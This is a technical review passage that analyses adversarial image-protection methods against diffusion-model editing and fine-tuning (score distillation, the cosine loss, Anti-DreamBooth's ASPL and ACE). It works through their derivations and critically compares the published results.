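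If clean latents follow a Gaussian distribution with variance v along some direction, the denoiser's derivative along that direction is √(1 − ᾱ_t)/(ᾱ_t v + 1 − ᾱ_t). At step 500 of Ho and colleagues' schedule, this gives 0.96 for v = 1 and 1.04 for v = 0, so the identity matrix is a close approximation. At step 10 the values are about 0.04 and 23, so the exact gradient comes almost entirely from directions in which clean latents hardly vary, while score distillation weights all directions equally. The derivative is always positive in this Gaussian case, so replacing it with the identity changes the size of each component of the latent gradient but not its sign. Real latents are not Gaussian, and the encoder's Jacobian mixes the components before PGD takes signs, so the two methods can still move individual pixels differently.

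In practice the difference seems small. Xue and colleagues tracked the training loss at fixed timesteps during attacks with and without J_θ, and the two curves nearly coincided.

### The algorithm

Xue and colleagues' pseudocode repeats these operations at every PGD step:

1. Copy the current image x and discard the record of earlier steps, so that the derivatives concern this step alone.
2. Compute the latent z₀ = ℰ(x), keeping the encoder's intermediate results.
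3. Draw a timestep t and noise ε, and mix the noise into the latent to obtain z_t.
4. Run the denoiser on z_t with gradient tracking off, and subtract ε from its prediction. The difference is r.
5. Pass r backwards through the encoder, as if it were the derivative of some loss with respect to z₀. The result is J_ℰᵀr, with one number for each pixel value.
6. Use these numbers as the gradient in the usual signed update and clipping, with a plus to raise the loss or a minus to lower it.

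The saving comes from the fourth operation. The denoiser runs forwards once, and the program doesn't need to store anything for a backward pass.

Xue and colleagues found that the shortcut needed about 8 GB of memory and 30 seconds per image, roughly half of what AdvDM needed and the same as PhotoGuard's encoder loss. On a newer graphics card, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, found that it again halved AdvDM's time, from 11.1 to 5.5 seconds, but reduced memory only from 5.1 to 4.6 GB. How much memory the shortcut saves evidently depends on how the exact gradient is computed. A program can also compute that gradient in little memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them.

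When Xue and colleagues used the shortcut to raise the loss, protection stayed about the same as with AdvDM. They edited the protected pictures with SDEdit at three strengths and measured FID values of 243, 257 and 299, compared with 252, 254 and 297 for AdvDM.

### A different quantity with an exact gradient

Score distillation began as an approximation, but Poole and colleagues showed that, averaged over the noise, it is the gradient of another quantity. Let q(z_t|x) be the distribution of noisy latents that one image x can produce at step t. It is a Gaussian centred on √ᾱ_t z₀. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares it with p_t, the distribution of noisy latents under the model:

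KL(q‖p_t) = E_q[log q(z_t|x) − log p_t(z_t)]

Changing the image moves the centre of q but leaves its width alone, so the average of log q stays constant. Only −E log p_t(z_t) varies. By the formula for the score, its derivative with respect to z₀ is √(ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t)) times the average predicted noise. The true noise ε averages to zero, so one can subtract it without changing the result, and the chain rule adds the encoder's Jacobian:

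∇_x KL = √(ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t)) · J_ℰᵀ · E[ε_θ(z_t, t) − ε]

Apart from the weight on each step, this is g averaged over ε. Subtracting ε makes each draw less noisy, and Poole and colleagues found that it speeds up the optimisation.

Raising the KL divergence makes the noisy versions of the image improbable under the model. Liang and colleagues wanted AdvDM to do something close to this, but its loss is only an upper bound on the improbability of the image. The shortcut therefore has a better theoretical justification than the exact gradient it replaces, if the denoiser estimates the score accurately. Lowering the divergence makes the noisy versions more probable, which seems contrary to the aim of protecting the image.

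### Why a more probable latent can spoil an edit

The predicted noise implies an estimate ẑ₀ of the clean latent, namely whatever remains when one removes that noise from z_t. Comparing this with the formula that produced z_t gives

r = √(ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t)) · (z₀ − ẑ₀)

So a step that lowers the loss by score distillation moves the latent towards the denoiser's estimate of it, and a step that raises the loss moves it away. Training with squared error teaches the denoiser to estimate the average of all the clean latents that could have produced z_t. When the noise is heavy, many different latents could have produced it, so their average lacks the detail of each one.

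Xue and colleagues make a similar argument with the KL divergence. They assume that the model has learned its training set exactly, so its distribution has a spike at every training picture and nothing in between. Noise smears the spikes into one another. They argue that the optimisation brings the noisy image closer to this smeared distribution by moving the image towards the blurred average of the training data.

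The smallest example has two training pictures, each a single number, −1 (dark) and +1 (light), which are equally common. For a noisy value z_t, the best estimate of the clean value is tanh(√ᾱ_t z_t/(1 − ᾱ_t)). Take an image at exactly +1, a perfect copy of a training picture, and average this estimate over the noise:

| Step | Weight of image | Weight of noise | Average estimate for an image at +1 |
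|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.995 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.08 |

At step 500 the noisy value contains almost no information about which picture it came from, so the estimate lies near the middle. Lowering the loss there pulls a perfect training picture towards 0, a grey that occurs nowhere in the data. Without a perturbation budget, repeated updates at step 300 or step 500 would bring the image to exactly 0. At step 100 it would stay near +1, and an image that started at 0.3 would move towards +1 and become more like a real picture. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the behaviour changes near step 190. An attack that draws t uniformly from all 1,000 steps therefore pulls the image towards the middle in about four-fifths of its draws.

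This argument is only heuristic. Poole and colleagues describe the loss as mode-seeking, meaning that lowering it moves the image towards peaks of the distribution. The average attracts the image only because heavy noise merges the peaks into one. The budget also keeps the image far from the average. With a budget of 16/255, or about 0.125 on this scale, the image at +1 could only reach about 0.87. The encoder can magnify the change in the latent, but the latent still only moves towards an average. A real denoiser also averages over pictures that fit the visible layout rather than over a memorised list of spikes, and the decoder may not turn an average of latents into a blurred picture.

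Better support comes from *Delta Denoising Score* (Hertz, Aberman and Cohen-Or, 2023), a paper on image editing that has nothing to do with protection. It used score distillation to adapt existing pictures to new prompts, and the pictures lost detail well beyond the parts that the prompts were meant to change. In the most telling test, a picture that a model had generated from the prompt "Panda snowboarding" was optimised with the same prompt. It should have needed no changes, but it became blurry. Hertz and colleagues attribute this to an unwanted component of the gradient that smooths the picture and pulls it towards particular modes, and they do not mention an average of the training data. Their optimisation also used text guidance and no perturbation budget, so it shows how the gradient tends to change a picture, but not how strongly it would change a protected one.

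Within the budget, the protected picture still looks sharp, but its latent decodes to a blurred picture, and Xue and colleagues found the same blur in the edits. Lowering the loss made the noise on this latent easier to predict, so the denoiser can predict it very well. The denoiser tends to leave the missing detail out, because the blurred latent is already probable under the model. The edit therefore fails even though the training loss is low and every noise prediction may be good.

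### The 2023 survey

Xue and colleagues combined the two choices, shortcut and direction, into several methods. SDS(+) raises the loss with the shortcut and SDS(−) lowers it. AdvDM(−) lowers the loss with the exact gradient. SDST lowers the loss with the shortcut and also pulls the latent towards a target, as PhotoGuard does. (One sentence in the paper swaps ascent and descent, but its equations and tables fit these definitions, and Xue and Chen later also describe SDS(−) as gradient descent.)

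They protected 100 anime pictures, 100 portraits, 200 landscapes and 200 artworks, using 100 steps of size 1/255 and a budget of 16/255. To test editing, they ran SDEdit with a plain prompt for each type of image, such as "a portrait photo". They also asked 53 people to rank the methods by how natural the protected images looked and, separately, by how strong the protection was, with 5 points for the best rank. In the table, SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS compare the protected image with the original, and FID is for the edits at the highest of the three strengths.

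| Method | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Naturalness, by survey | FID of edits | Protection, by survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | – | – | – | – | 84 | 1.16 |
| AdvDM | 0.714 | 29.1 | 0.437 | 2.94 | 297 | 2.03 |
| Mist | 0.689 | 28.9 | 0.453 | 2.44 | 372 | 3.19 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.684 | 29.0 | 0.456 | 2.27 | 375 | 3.23 |
| AdvDM(−) | 0.677 | 28.8 | 0.445 | – | 221 | – |
| SDS(+) | 0.719 | 29.4 | 0.426 | – | 299 | – |
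| SDS(−) | 0.698 | 29.6 | 0.425 | 4.55 | 232 | 4.34 |
| SDST (λ = 5) | 0.699 | 29.3 | 0.439 | 2.75 | 323 | 3.56 |

The methods score almost the same on the three image measures, and AdvDM even scores better than SDS(−) on SSIM, but the survey respondents distinguished the methods clearly. SDS(−) averaged 4.55 in rankings of five methods, so it came first in at least 55 per cent of them. Xue and colleagues observed that its perturbation follows the edges of the picture, where it is less conspicuous than the same amount of change in a clear sky. However, ranks don't measure how large the difference looked, and about 30 per cent of the respondents took the survey on a phone, where fine noise is harder to see.

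The survey also doesn't show which of the two changes made the perturbation more natural, because SDS(−) differs from AdvDM in both the direction and the gradient. Respondents didn't see SDS(+) or AdvDM(−), each of which differs from AdvDM in only one of these. Xue and colleagues credit the direction, based on their own examples. SDST also lowers the loss but scored slightly below AdvDM, which suggests that a target image cancels most of the benefit.

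Human ratings and FID disagree about protection. People gave SDS(−) the highest score, but by FID its edits were closer to ordinary pictures than AdvDM's were. Blur probably explains much of this. A blurred landscape may still have most of the classifier features that FID compares, whereas garish colours and chaotic textures disturb them. Xue and colleagues also measured the similarity between the edit and the original in the feature space of an image-and-text model, where lower similarity means stronger protection. SDS(−) scored 0.64 and AdvDM 0.71, but Mist and PhotoGuard were stronger than either, at 0.59. The ranking by people is more relevant if the owner wants edits that look bad, but the survey was small, with 53 respondents and 16 questions.

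SDST can be tuned between the two kinds of failure, but the paper is unclear about how. It describes λ as the weight on the pull towards the target, yet the edits had an FID of 365 at λ = 1, close to PhotoGuard's, and only 323 at λ = 5. λ may instead weight the other term. SDST needed about 10 GB of memory and 45 seconds per image.

Later tests by others confirm that SDS disrupts edits, but they don't show that it does so better than AdvDM. Hong, Son and colleagues (2025) studied editors based on inversion in *DIA*. These editors run the denoising process backwards to find a noise pattern that reproduces the photograph, then denoise that pattern with a new prompt. They describe SDS as lowering the loss. Across nine such editing procedures and 700 pictures, regions that an edit should have left alone had an average PSNR of 24.4 dB without protection, 20.6 with SDS and 19.6 with AdvDM. AdvDM's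 lead is modest, but it was also ahead on structure, SSIM and LPIPS.

### Why a blurred latent need not stop fine-tuning

In their own summary of the methods, Xue and colleagues give SDS(−) and AdvDM(−) one star out of three against textual inversion, and AdvDM, SDS(+) and SDST three. By these ratings, raising the loss works better against textual inversion than lowering it, unless the owner adds a target.

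Park and colleagues measured the weakness on faces. They protected four pictures of each of 20 people with a budget of 12/255, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them with LoRA, and generated 16 pictures per person. Their face score multiplies the share of pictures with a detectable face by the similarity to the real person, so a lower score means better protection. SDS(−) made the least visible changes of the methods compared, with an LPIPS of 0.174 against 0.219 for AdvDM. But PhotoGuard had a face score of 0.151 and AdvDM 0.345, while SDS(−) had 0.498, which is worse than the 0.443 without any protection. With 20 people, that last difference may be partly chance, but there is no sign that SDS(−) protected them.

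SDS(−) lowers the same loss that fine-tuning minimises. In Park and colleagues' notation, fine-tuning changes the model's weights using a gradient equal to the residual r multiplied by a Jacobian with respect to those weights. A perturbation that shrinks r therefore produces pictures that the model already handles well, and fine-tuning on them can proceed smoothly. Park and colleagues saw the same problem with a different loss, which uses squared error to pull the residual towards a target and shrinks it as a side effect. At every budget up to 8/255, that loss gave worse results on faces than no protection.

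In image classification, adding noise that lowers the loss can block learning. *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models* (2023) explains that if the loss on a picture is already low, a classifier has less to learn from it. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of these methods, this error-minimising noise often protects better than loss-raising noise when all pictures of a class share one perturbation. A classifier can then recognise the class from the perturbation and ignore the picture.

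A denoiser has no comparable way to avoid learning the picture's content. It has to predict noise that the training program draws afresh each time, and a perturbation computed beforehand can't contain that noise. To tell noise from content, the model still has to learn what the person looks like. SDS(−) also computes each image's perturbation separately, against a fixed model, so it doesn't give the images a common signal that the model could learn instead.

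Blur also disrupts fine-tuning less than it disrupts editing. An edit starts from the latent of one picture, so detail missing from that latent is likely to be missing from the result. Fine-tuning combines several pictures, and much of what identifies a face, such as its proportions, survives moderate blur. At the noisier timesteps, the added noise covers fine detail, so the model learns nearly the same thing from a blurred latent as from a sharp one. After fine-tuning, it can fill in skin and hair detail using what it learned about faces in pretraining.

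Two further results from Park and colleagues fit this account. The model fine-tuned on SDS(−) images produced lower-quality pictures than the one fine-tuned on unprotected images, scoring 22.8 against 14.4 on BRISQUE, an automatic measure on which higher is worse. It seems to have learned some of the damage along with the face. For artworks, where the owner wants to protect a style, SDS(−) did reduce similarity to the artist's style, from 0.379 to 0.293, while AdvDM reduced it only to 0.359. Brushwork and texture, which blurring removes, matter more to style than to a person's identity.

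## Cosine similarity: changing the direction of the predicted noise, not its size

Xue and colleagues found that perturbing the latent directly to raise the training loss hardly disturbed the denoiser, and suggested that the denoiser's random inputs might make it robust. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Latent Diffusion Model-Based Image Mimicry via Angle Shifting and Ensemble Learning*, attributed this partly to the squared error. A perturbation can raise the squared error by making the predicted noise longer. The denoiser then subtracts a longer vector, and part of that vector cancels the perturbation. They replaced the squared error with a loss that depends only on the direction of the predicted noise, and also made the gradients steadier. Their full method disrupts edits more than AdvDM does, but the new loss accounts for only a small part of the gain.

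### How the denoiser can cancel a perturbation

Suppose a perturbation has moved the clean latent from z₀ to z₀ + δ_z. The noisy latent then contains an extra √ᾱ_t · δ_z, and the average result of one denoising step is

μ = (1/√α_t) · (z_t + √ᾱ_t · δ_z − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ)

where z_t is the noisy latent without the perturbation and ε_θ is the noise predicted from the perturbed one. The perturbation enters with a plus and the predicted noise with a minus, so any part of ε_θ that points along δ_z works against the perturbation.

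Li and colleagues leave out the coefficients that depend on t and study δ_z − ε_θ. They split ε_θ into a part parallel to δ_z, called the cancellation vector, and a part perpendicular to δ_z. With u = δ_z/‖δ_z‖, the cancellation vector is (ε_θ · u)u. Subtracting it from δ_z gives the effective vector, the part of the perturbation that survives.

For example, let δ_z = (4, 0) and ε_θ = (1, 2). The cancellation vector is (1, 0) and the effective vector is (3, 0). If the prediction doubles to (2, 4), the cancellation vector becomes (2, 0) and the effective vector shrinks to (2, 0). Rotating the original prediction to (0, 2.24), which barely changes its length, would leave the whole perturbation in place.

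Li and colleagues tracked these lengths at t = 100 while PGD raised the squared error. The cancellation vector grew along with the perturbation, and the effective vector became shorter.

### The cosine loss

Their replacement is

maximise E[1 − cos(ε_θ(z_t, t), ε)] over δ

where ε is the true noise. Other methods apply cosine similarity to attention maps or hidden states, but here it compares the predicted noise with the true noise.

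Take a true noise of (1, 0) and two wrong predictions:

| Prediction | Squared error | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), twice as long | 1 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), turned by 53 degrees | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Squared error rates the longer prediction as the worse one, whereas the cosine loss does not count it as an error at all. An identity connects the two losses:

‖ε_θ − ε‖² = (‖ε_θ‖ − ‖ε‖)² + 2‖ε_θ‖‖ε‖ · (1 − cos(ε_θ, ε))

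The squared error between two vectors is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared difference in their lengths, and the second is the cosine loss multiplied by twice the product of their lengths. Squared error therefore already rewards a change of direction, and the cosine loss removes the reward for a change of length.

### The gradient

Write a for the predicted noise and b for the true noise. Differentiating a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖) with respect to a gives

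∇_a cos(a, b) = b/(‖a‖‖b‖) − (a·b) · a/(‖a‖³‖b‖)

The dot product of this gradient with the prediction a is a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖) − a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖) = 0, so the two are perpendicular. A very small step along the gradient turns the prediction without changing its length.

Since b = a − r, where r is the residual, the same formula gives

∇_a (1 − cos(a, b)) = r_⊥/(‖a‖‖b‖)

where r_⊥ is the part of the residual perpendicular to the prediction. The corresponding gradient of the squared error is 2r. For the prediction (0.6, 0.8), the residual is (−0.4, 0.8), so the squared-error gradient is (−0.8, 1.6). Removing its component along the prediction leaves (−1.28, 0.96), which is exactly twice the cosine gradient of (−0.64, 0.48).

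The guarantee about length holds only for very small steps. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained with cosine similarity and proved that a step along its gradient never shortens the vector. In the example, half a step along the cosine gradient leads from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.28, 1.04), which increases the length from 1 to 1.08. PGD also doesn't move the prediction directly. The gradient passes back through the denoiser and the encoder, and the algorithm then takes its sign for every pixel value, so the prediction may become longer or shorter.

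The formula also suggests that switching losses should make little difference at first. If a trained denoiser's residual pointed systematically along its prediction, shrinking all predictions slightly would reduce the training loss, so training should have removed most of this component on ordinary pictures. r_⊥ should therefore start out nearly equal to r, and the two gradients should differ mainly in scale, which the sign function discards. The gradients can diverge later, once the perturbation has pushed the latent away from the latents the denoiser was trained on.

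### Putting the coefficients back

The cancellation argument depends on coefficients that Li and colleagues left out, which determine how much of the perturbation a given prediction removes. *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, in which √β_t rises linearly from √0.00085 to √0.012 over 1,000 steps. At t = 100, the coefficient of δ_z is therefore about 0.946 and that of the predicted noise is about 0.0043, so a cancellation vector as long as the perturbation would remove less than half a per cent of it in that step.

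An edit consists of many steps, however, and the small subtractions add up. Li and colleagues edited with DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way. Let y_t = z_t/√ᾱ_t be the rescaled latent and s_t = √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) the ratio of noise to image at step t. A DDIM step from t to an earlier step t′ is

y_t′ = y_t − (s_t − s_t′) · ε_θ

Suppose that the residual r is the same at every step of the run, so that the denoiser always predicts ε + r. The true noise ε cancels the noise that the editor added, and the run ends at

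z₀ + δ_z − s_t · r

where t is the step at which the edit began. For edit strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which start near steps 100, 200 and 300, s_t is 0.34, 0.57 and 0.83. It reaches 1 near step 350.

So cancellation can matter over a whole edit, but less than it does in the simplified expression δ_z − ε_θ. If the perturbation grows by 1 and the cancellation vector by 2, the simplified effective vector shrinks by 1. With the weight of 0.34, the surviving part grows by 0.32 instead. At an edit strength of 0.3, it would shrink by 0.66. The shrinkage that Li and colleagues saw at t = 100 may therefore not occur in an edit that starts there. This calculation is approximate, because a real denoiser receives a new input at each step and its error changes.

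The full-run formula also shows that the residual, not the whole predicted noise, does the cancelling. The distinction is small for a fresh draw of noise. The noise has 16,384 entries and a length of about 128, but its component along a direction chosen beforehand is typically only about 1, so a much longer cancellation vector must come mostly from the residual.

Raising the squared-error training loss can even favour perturbations that the denoiser is good at removing. Suppose the denoiser removes the perturbation completely, so that the run ends at z₀. The residual must then be δ_z/s_t, which is about 2.9 times the perturbation for an edit that starts at t = 100. The squared error is therefore large even though the edit is unharmed.

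The cosine loss has the same problem. With fresh noise, δ_z is nearly perpendicular to ε, so a residual along δ_z changes the prediction's direction as well as its length. If the perturbation has length 10, removing it completely requires a residual of length 29, which raises the cosine loss from 0 to about 0.025, although the edit is again unharmed. The cosine loss prevents PGD from gaining by lengthening the predicted noise, but it needs to exclude changes along the perturbation instead.

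A prediction that points in the right direction but is too long can also damage the edit. If the denoiser predicts 2ε throughout, the run ends at z₀ + δ_z − s_t · ε, which contains as much noise as the latent the edit started from. The owner would want this result, but the cosine loss does not reward it. The residual's component perpendicular to δ_z can also damage the edit, even when the component along δ_z cancels the perturbation. Losses on the predicted edit measure the combined change δ_z − s_t · r more directly.

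The case for the cosine loss is therefore mainly empirical. Li and colleagues found that, at t = 100, it kept the predicted noise from growing and made the effective vector longer, while squared error did the opposite. This shows that the loss changes the optimisation roughly as intended at one timestep, but not whether it ruins more edits.

### Steadier gradients

Their other explanation for the denoiser's robustness is that each PGD step follows a different random gradient. They compared gradients for ten draws of noise at t = 700 and found irregular patterns with no stable direction. They propose drawing ε once for each image and keeping it fixed throughout the optimisation, while the timestep continues to vary.

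This seems to conflict with AdvDM, where a variant without repeated draws did worse against textual inversion, but Li and colleagues still vary the timestep, and they tested editing rather than textual inversion. With fixed noise, the perturbation might fail when the editor uses a different draw. The edits described below show no such failure, although they would be a weak test if they used the same noise.

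The second change is to average gradients over several timesteps before changing the pixels. Li and colleagues treat the denoiser at different timesteps as if it were several models that one perturbation has to disrupt at once. They found that gradients at small timesteps mostly reflect the noise, while those at large timesteps contain more of the picture's detail.

The procedure starts with 100 random timesteps in ascending order. It divides them into 20 groups of five by taking every twentieth entry. If the timesteps were 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000, the first group would be 10, 210, 410, 610 and 810. Every group thus spans most of the range. For each group, the method computes five gradients with respect to the latent, divides each by its standard deviation so that none dominates, and averages them:

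g = (1/5) · Σ_j g_j/σ_j

It then takes one PGD step on the pixels. It still makes 100 passes through the denoiser in total, but updates the pixels only 20 times. With steps of 1/255 and a budget of 8/255, 20 updates are enough for any pixel value to reach its limit.

### The exact gradient in two stages

Score distillation saves memory by leaving out the denoiser's Jacobian J_θ, whereas Li and colleagues save memory without changing the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is J_ℰᵀ multiplied by the gradient with respect to the latent, so a program can compute the two factors one after the other.

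It first encodes the picture without keeping the encoder's intermediate results. It then treats the latent as an ordinary input, runs the denoiser forwards and backwards, and stores the resulting gradient of 16,384 numbers. After that it can remove the denoiser from the graphics card, run the encoder again, and pass the stored numbers back through it to the pixels. In Li and colleagues' notation, the first stage computes

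z* = z + ∂L/∂z

and the second uses z* − z, which is just the latent gradient, to update the picture:

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + a · sign(J_ℰᵀ(z* − z)) )

One round of this gives the same update as ordinary PGD, but the GPU never has to hold the denoiser and the encoder in memory at the same time. Unlike score distillation, the method still backpropagates through the denoiser.

Li and colleagues tested the scheme on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory, where their version of AdvDM could not process a 512 × 512 picture in the usual way. They compared three solutions using edits at strength 0.3, with higher LPIPS and FID values meaning stronger protection. Cutting the picture into tiles and attacking each one separately gave an LPIPS of 0.188 and an FID of 29.7. Score distillation gave 0.200 and 33.7, and AdvDM with the two-stage gradient gave 0.402 and 74.0.

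The gap between the last two is much larger than one would expect from Xue and colleagues' results, in which dropping J_θ hardly changed how well raising the loss worked. Li and colleagues do not specify which version of score distillation they used, but they list it among the methods with an encoder target and elsewhere mention its option of lowering the loss. If they used a version with either feature, the comparison removes J_θ but also changes the direction of the loss or adds a target, so it doesn't show that the missing Jacobian caused the weaker protection.

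Memory has also become less of a problem, since ordinary AdvDM needed well under 12 GB in tests by Park and colleagues. The two-stage scheme is still useful for GPUs with little memory and for larger models.

### Results on faces and paintings

Li and colleagues took 500 faces from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and 20 paintings in each of 27 styles from WikiArt. They optimised every perturbation for 100 iterations with a budget of 8/255, then edited the pictures with SDEdit and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows LPIPS and FID for the edits.

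| Method | Faces, LPIPS at 0.1 | Faces, LPIPS at 0.3 | Faces, FID at 0.3 | Paintings, LPIPS at 0.3 | Paintings, FID at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.080 | 0.138 | 23.0 | – | – |
| Score distillation | 0.173 | 0.237 | 42.5 | 0.292 | 82.8 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.208 | 0.275 | 54.2 | 0.308 | 85.1 |
| Mist | 0.208 | 0.274 | 53.0 | 0.307 | 85.7 |
| AdvDM | 0.292 | 0.416 | 84.7 | 0.400 | 111.6 |
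| Li and colleagues, full method | 0.316 | 0.439 | 99.5 | 0.413 | 120.7 |

The full method scored best on every measure, at all three edit strengths and on both sets of pictures. Its lead over AdvDM was small compared with AdvDM's lead over the others. On paintings at strength 0.3, for instance, its LPIPS was 0.013 higher than AdvDM's, while AdvDM's was 0.092 higher than PhotoGuard's.

AdvDM's strong result also reverses the ranking by Xue and colleagues, which put PhotoGuard ahead by FID. They used a budget twice as large and different images, so the ranking of these methods in one experiment may not hold in another.

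The damage also looks different. At an edit strength of 0.5, Li and colleagues saw clear, smooth pictures with disrupted textures when the loss attacked the encoder, while AdvDM and their own method left a lot of fine-grained noise. They take the noise as a sign that the denoiser itself had failed. But the picture would look similar if the encoder had produced a noisy latent that the denoiser failed to clean, so the noise alone doesn't show which part was responsible.

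### How much comes from the cosine loss?

Li and colleagues also added their changes to AdvDM one at a time, using the faces. This is the most informative experiment in the paper because it separates the effect of the loss from that of the steadier gradients.

| Method | LPIPS at 0.1 | LPIPS at 0.2 | LPIPS at 0.3 | FID at 0.1 | FID at 0.2 | FID at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM (squared error) | 0.292 | 0.356 | 0.416 | 62.65 | 67.65 | 84.71 |
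| Cosine loss | 0.300 | 0.366 | 0.427 | 62.94 | 70.04 | 86.98 |
| Squared error, fixed noise | 0.303 | 0.367 | 0.429 | 63.46 | 74.01 | 94.36 |
| Cosine loss, fixed noise | 0.307 | 0.371 | 0.432 | 62.66 | 73.77 | 91.79 |
| Cosine loss, fixed noise, grouped timesteps | 0.316 | 0.380 | 0.439 | 66.59 | 79.04 | 99.46 |

At strength 0.1, the complete method raises LPIPS by 0.024. Switching to the cosine loss alone raises it by 0.008, a third as much. If the noise is already fixed, the switch adds only 0.004, or a sixth of the total gain. At strength 0.3, the complete method raises LPIPS by 0.023, while the cosine loss adds 0.011 on its own and 0.003 with fixed noise.

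The cosine loss contributes even less when measured by FID. On its own, it raises FID by 2.3 at strength 0.3, compared with a total gain of 14.8. With fixed noise, it lowers FID at all three strengths (from 94.36 to 91.79 at strength 0.3), and SSIM is the same with either loss at each strength.

Fixing the noise has a larger effect than changing the loss on every measure in the table. Grouping the timesteps then adds another 7.7 points of FID at strength 0.3. The ablation does not test squared error with both fixed noise and grouped timesteps, so it does not show whether the finished method needs the cosine loss.

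Li and colleagues describe each change as a significant improvement, but the table gives no repeated runs or error estimates. Differences of this size may not be reliable, judging by the memory experiment. AdvDM with the two-stage gradient should match ordinary AdvDM, yet at strength 0.3 its LPIPS was 0.402 instead of 0.416 and its FID was 74.0 instead of 84.7. The FID for score distillation was also lower there than in the main comparison, at 33.7 instead of 42.5, so something else in the set-up had probably changed. Still, both FID shifts are several times larger than the 2.3 points that the cosine loss adds on its own.

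The cosine loss does improve LPIPS at every strength, with and without fixed noise. It probably helps slightly with SDEdit, accounting for roughly an eighth to a half of the total LPIPS gain, and has little or no effect on FID. This fits the derivation, in which the two losses have nearly the same gradient direction at the start.

It is also unclear how visible the perturbations are, because the paper's main comparison holds the budget fixed but doesn't report PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS between the protected and original pictures. Steadier gradients could make the perturbation larger within the same budget, so part of the gain from fixed noise and grouping could come from changing the picture more. If the gradient signs were random, PGD would spread the changes to pixel values evenly between −8 and 8 levels, which gives a PSNR of about 34 dB. If each value always moved in the same direction, all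 the changes would end at −8 or 8, and PSNR would fall to about 30 dB. Real perturbations lie between these extremes.

The main results also cover only SDEdit, at fairly low edit strengths, and Park and colleagues did not include the method in their comparison of defences against personalisation. The cosine loss turns the predicted noise away from the true noise but doesn't specify a new direction. This may not be enough to disrupt fine-tuning on several pictures, because the errors on different pictures can point in unrelated directions.

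## Losses against fine-tuning: giving every image the same error

Fine-tuning is harder to disrupt than editing because the model's weights change after the owner has published the pictures. A perturbation that disrupts the original model may not disrupt the fine-tuned one.

Le and colleagues wrote out their two-level problem as follows. For pictures x₁, …, x_n with perturbations δ₁, …, δ_n, the owner tries to

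maximise Σ L(θ\*, x_i) over the δ_i, where θ\* minimises Σ L_DB(θ, x_i + δ_i)

L is the training loss, and L_DB is DreamBooth's version, which adds a term to preserve the wider class. The outer loss is computed on the clean pictures x_i, so the perturbations affect it only through the trained weights θ\*.

Suppose the model is a single number w, every clean picture of a person is 0, and training sets w to the average of the pictures it receives. The owner publishes two pictures and may shift each by at most 1. Shifting both up gives w = 1, so the trained model has a squared error of 1 on each clean picture. Shifting one up and the other down gives w = 0 and does no damage. In both cases, the original model, with w = 0, has a squared error of 1 on each shifted picture, so an owner who looks only at that model's loss can't tell which pair of shifts does damage.

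The most direct approach would be to differentiate through the whole training run. *MetaCloak* (2023) rules this out because most machines lack the memory to store about 1,000 training steps.

### Training a surrogate alongside the perturbation

Le and colleagues tried two approximations. The simpler one fine-tunes a surrogate on clean pictures of the person, freezes it, and raises its training loss on each picture with 100 PGD steps. The other, alternating surrogate and perturbation learning (ASPL), is what later papers usually mean by Anti-DreamBooth. It repeats these operations:

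1. Copy the current surrogate and fine-tune the copy on a separate set of clean pictures of the same person.
2. Use PGD to change the protected pictures so that the copy's training loss on them rises.
3. Discard the copy and fine-tune the surrogate itself on the newly perturbed pictures.

Park and colleagues ran the official version with 50 rounds, each with three training steps and six PGD steps. Over the rounds, ASPL's surrogate comes to resemble the model that a stranger would train on the protected pictures. But PGD treats the weights as constant when computing each gradient, so it ignores how δ changes them. It also raises the loss on the perturbed pictures instead of the clean ones.

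Le and colleagues tested ASPL, which follows the weights, and the frozen surrogate on 50 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, with four protected pictures of each person. Without protection, FDFR was 0.07 and ISM was 0.63. ASPL raised FDFR to 0.63 and lowered ISM to 0.33. The frozen surrogate lowered ISM by the same amount but raised FDFR only to 0.56. On CelebA-HQ, following the weights made little difference, and the frozen surrogate did slightly better, with an FDFR of 0.34 and an ISM of 0.48, compared with 0.31 and 0.50 for ASPL.

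The protection also depends on how many pictures are perturbed. When one of the four training pictures was clean, ISM on VGGFace2 rose from 0.33 to 0.43. With two clean pictures it was 0.53, and with three it was 0.61, almost as high as without protection.

*MetaCloak* keeps the alternating scheme but trains several surrogates to find perturbations that work across different models and training runs. This takes a lot of computation, about 28 minutes per picture in Park and colleagues' tests. In those tests its face score was 0.331, worse than Anti-DreamBooth's 0.311 (lower is better).

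Le and colleagues knew that perturbations computed separately for each image might push the model in different directions and cancel out, so they also tried pulling every image towards a single target. This targeted version of ASPL had an FDFR of 0.07 and an ISM of 0.57 on VGGFace2, hardly different from no protection, and they dropped the idea.

### One target for every picture

Zheng and colleagues took it up again with a simpler loss, which they call ACE, for "attacking with consistent errors":

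minimise E‖ε_θ(z_t, t) − 𝒯‖² over δ

The target 𝒯 is the latent of a chosen image and is the same for every picture, timestep and noise sample. The correct prediction is the noise ε, which changes with each sample, so the loss cannot reach zero unless the denoiser ignores its input. For the protection to work, the errors on all the protected pictures only have to be biased in the same direction.

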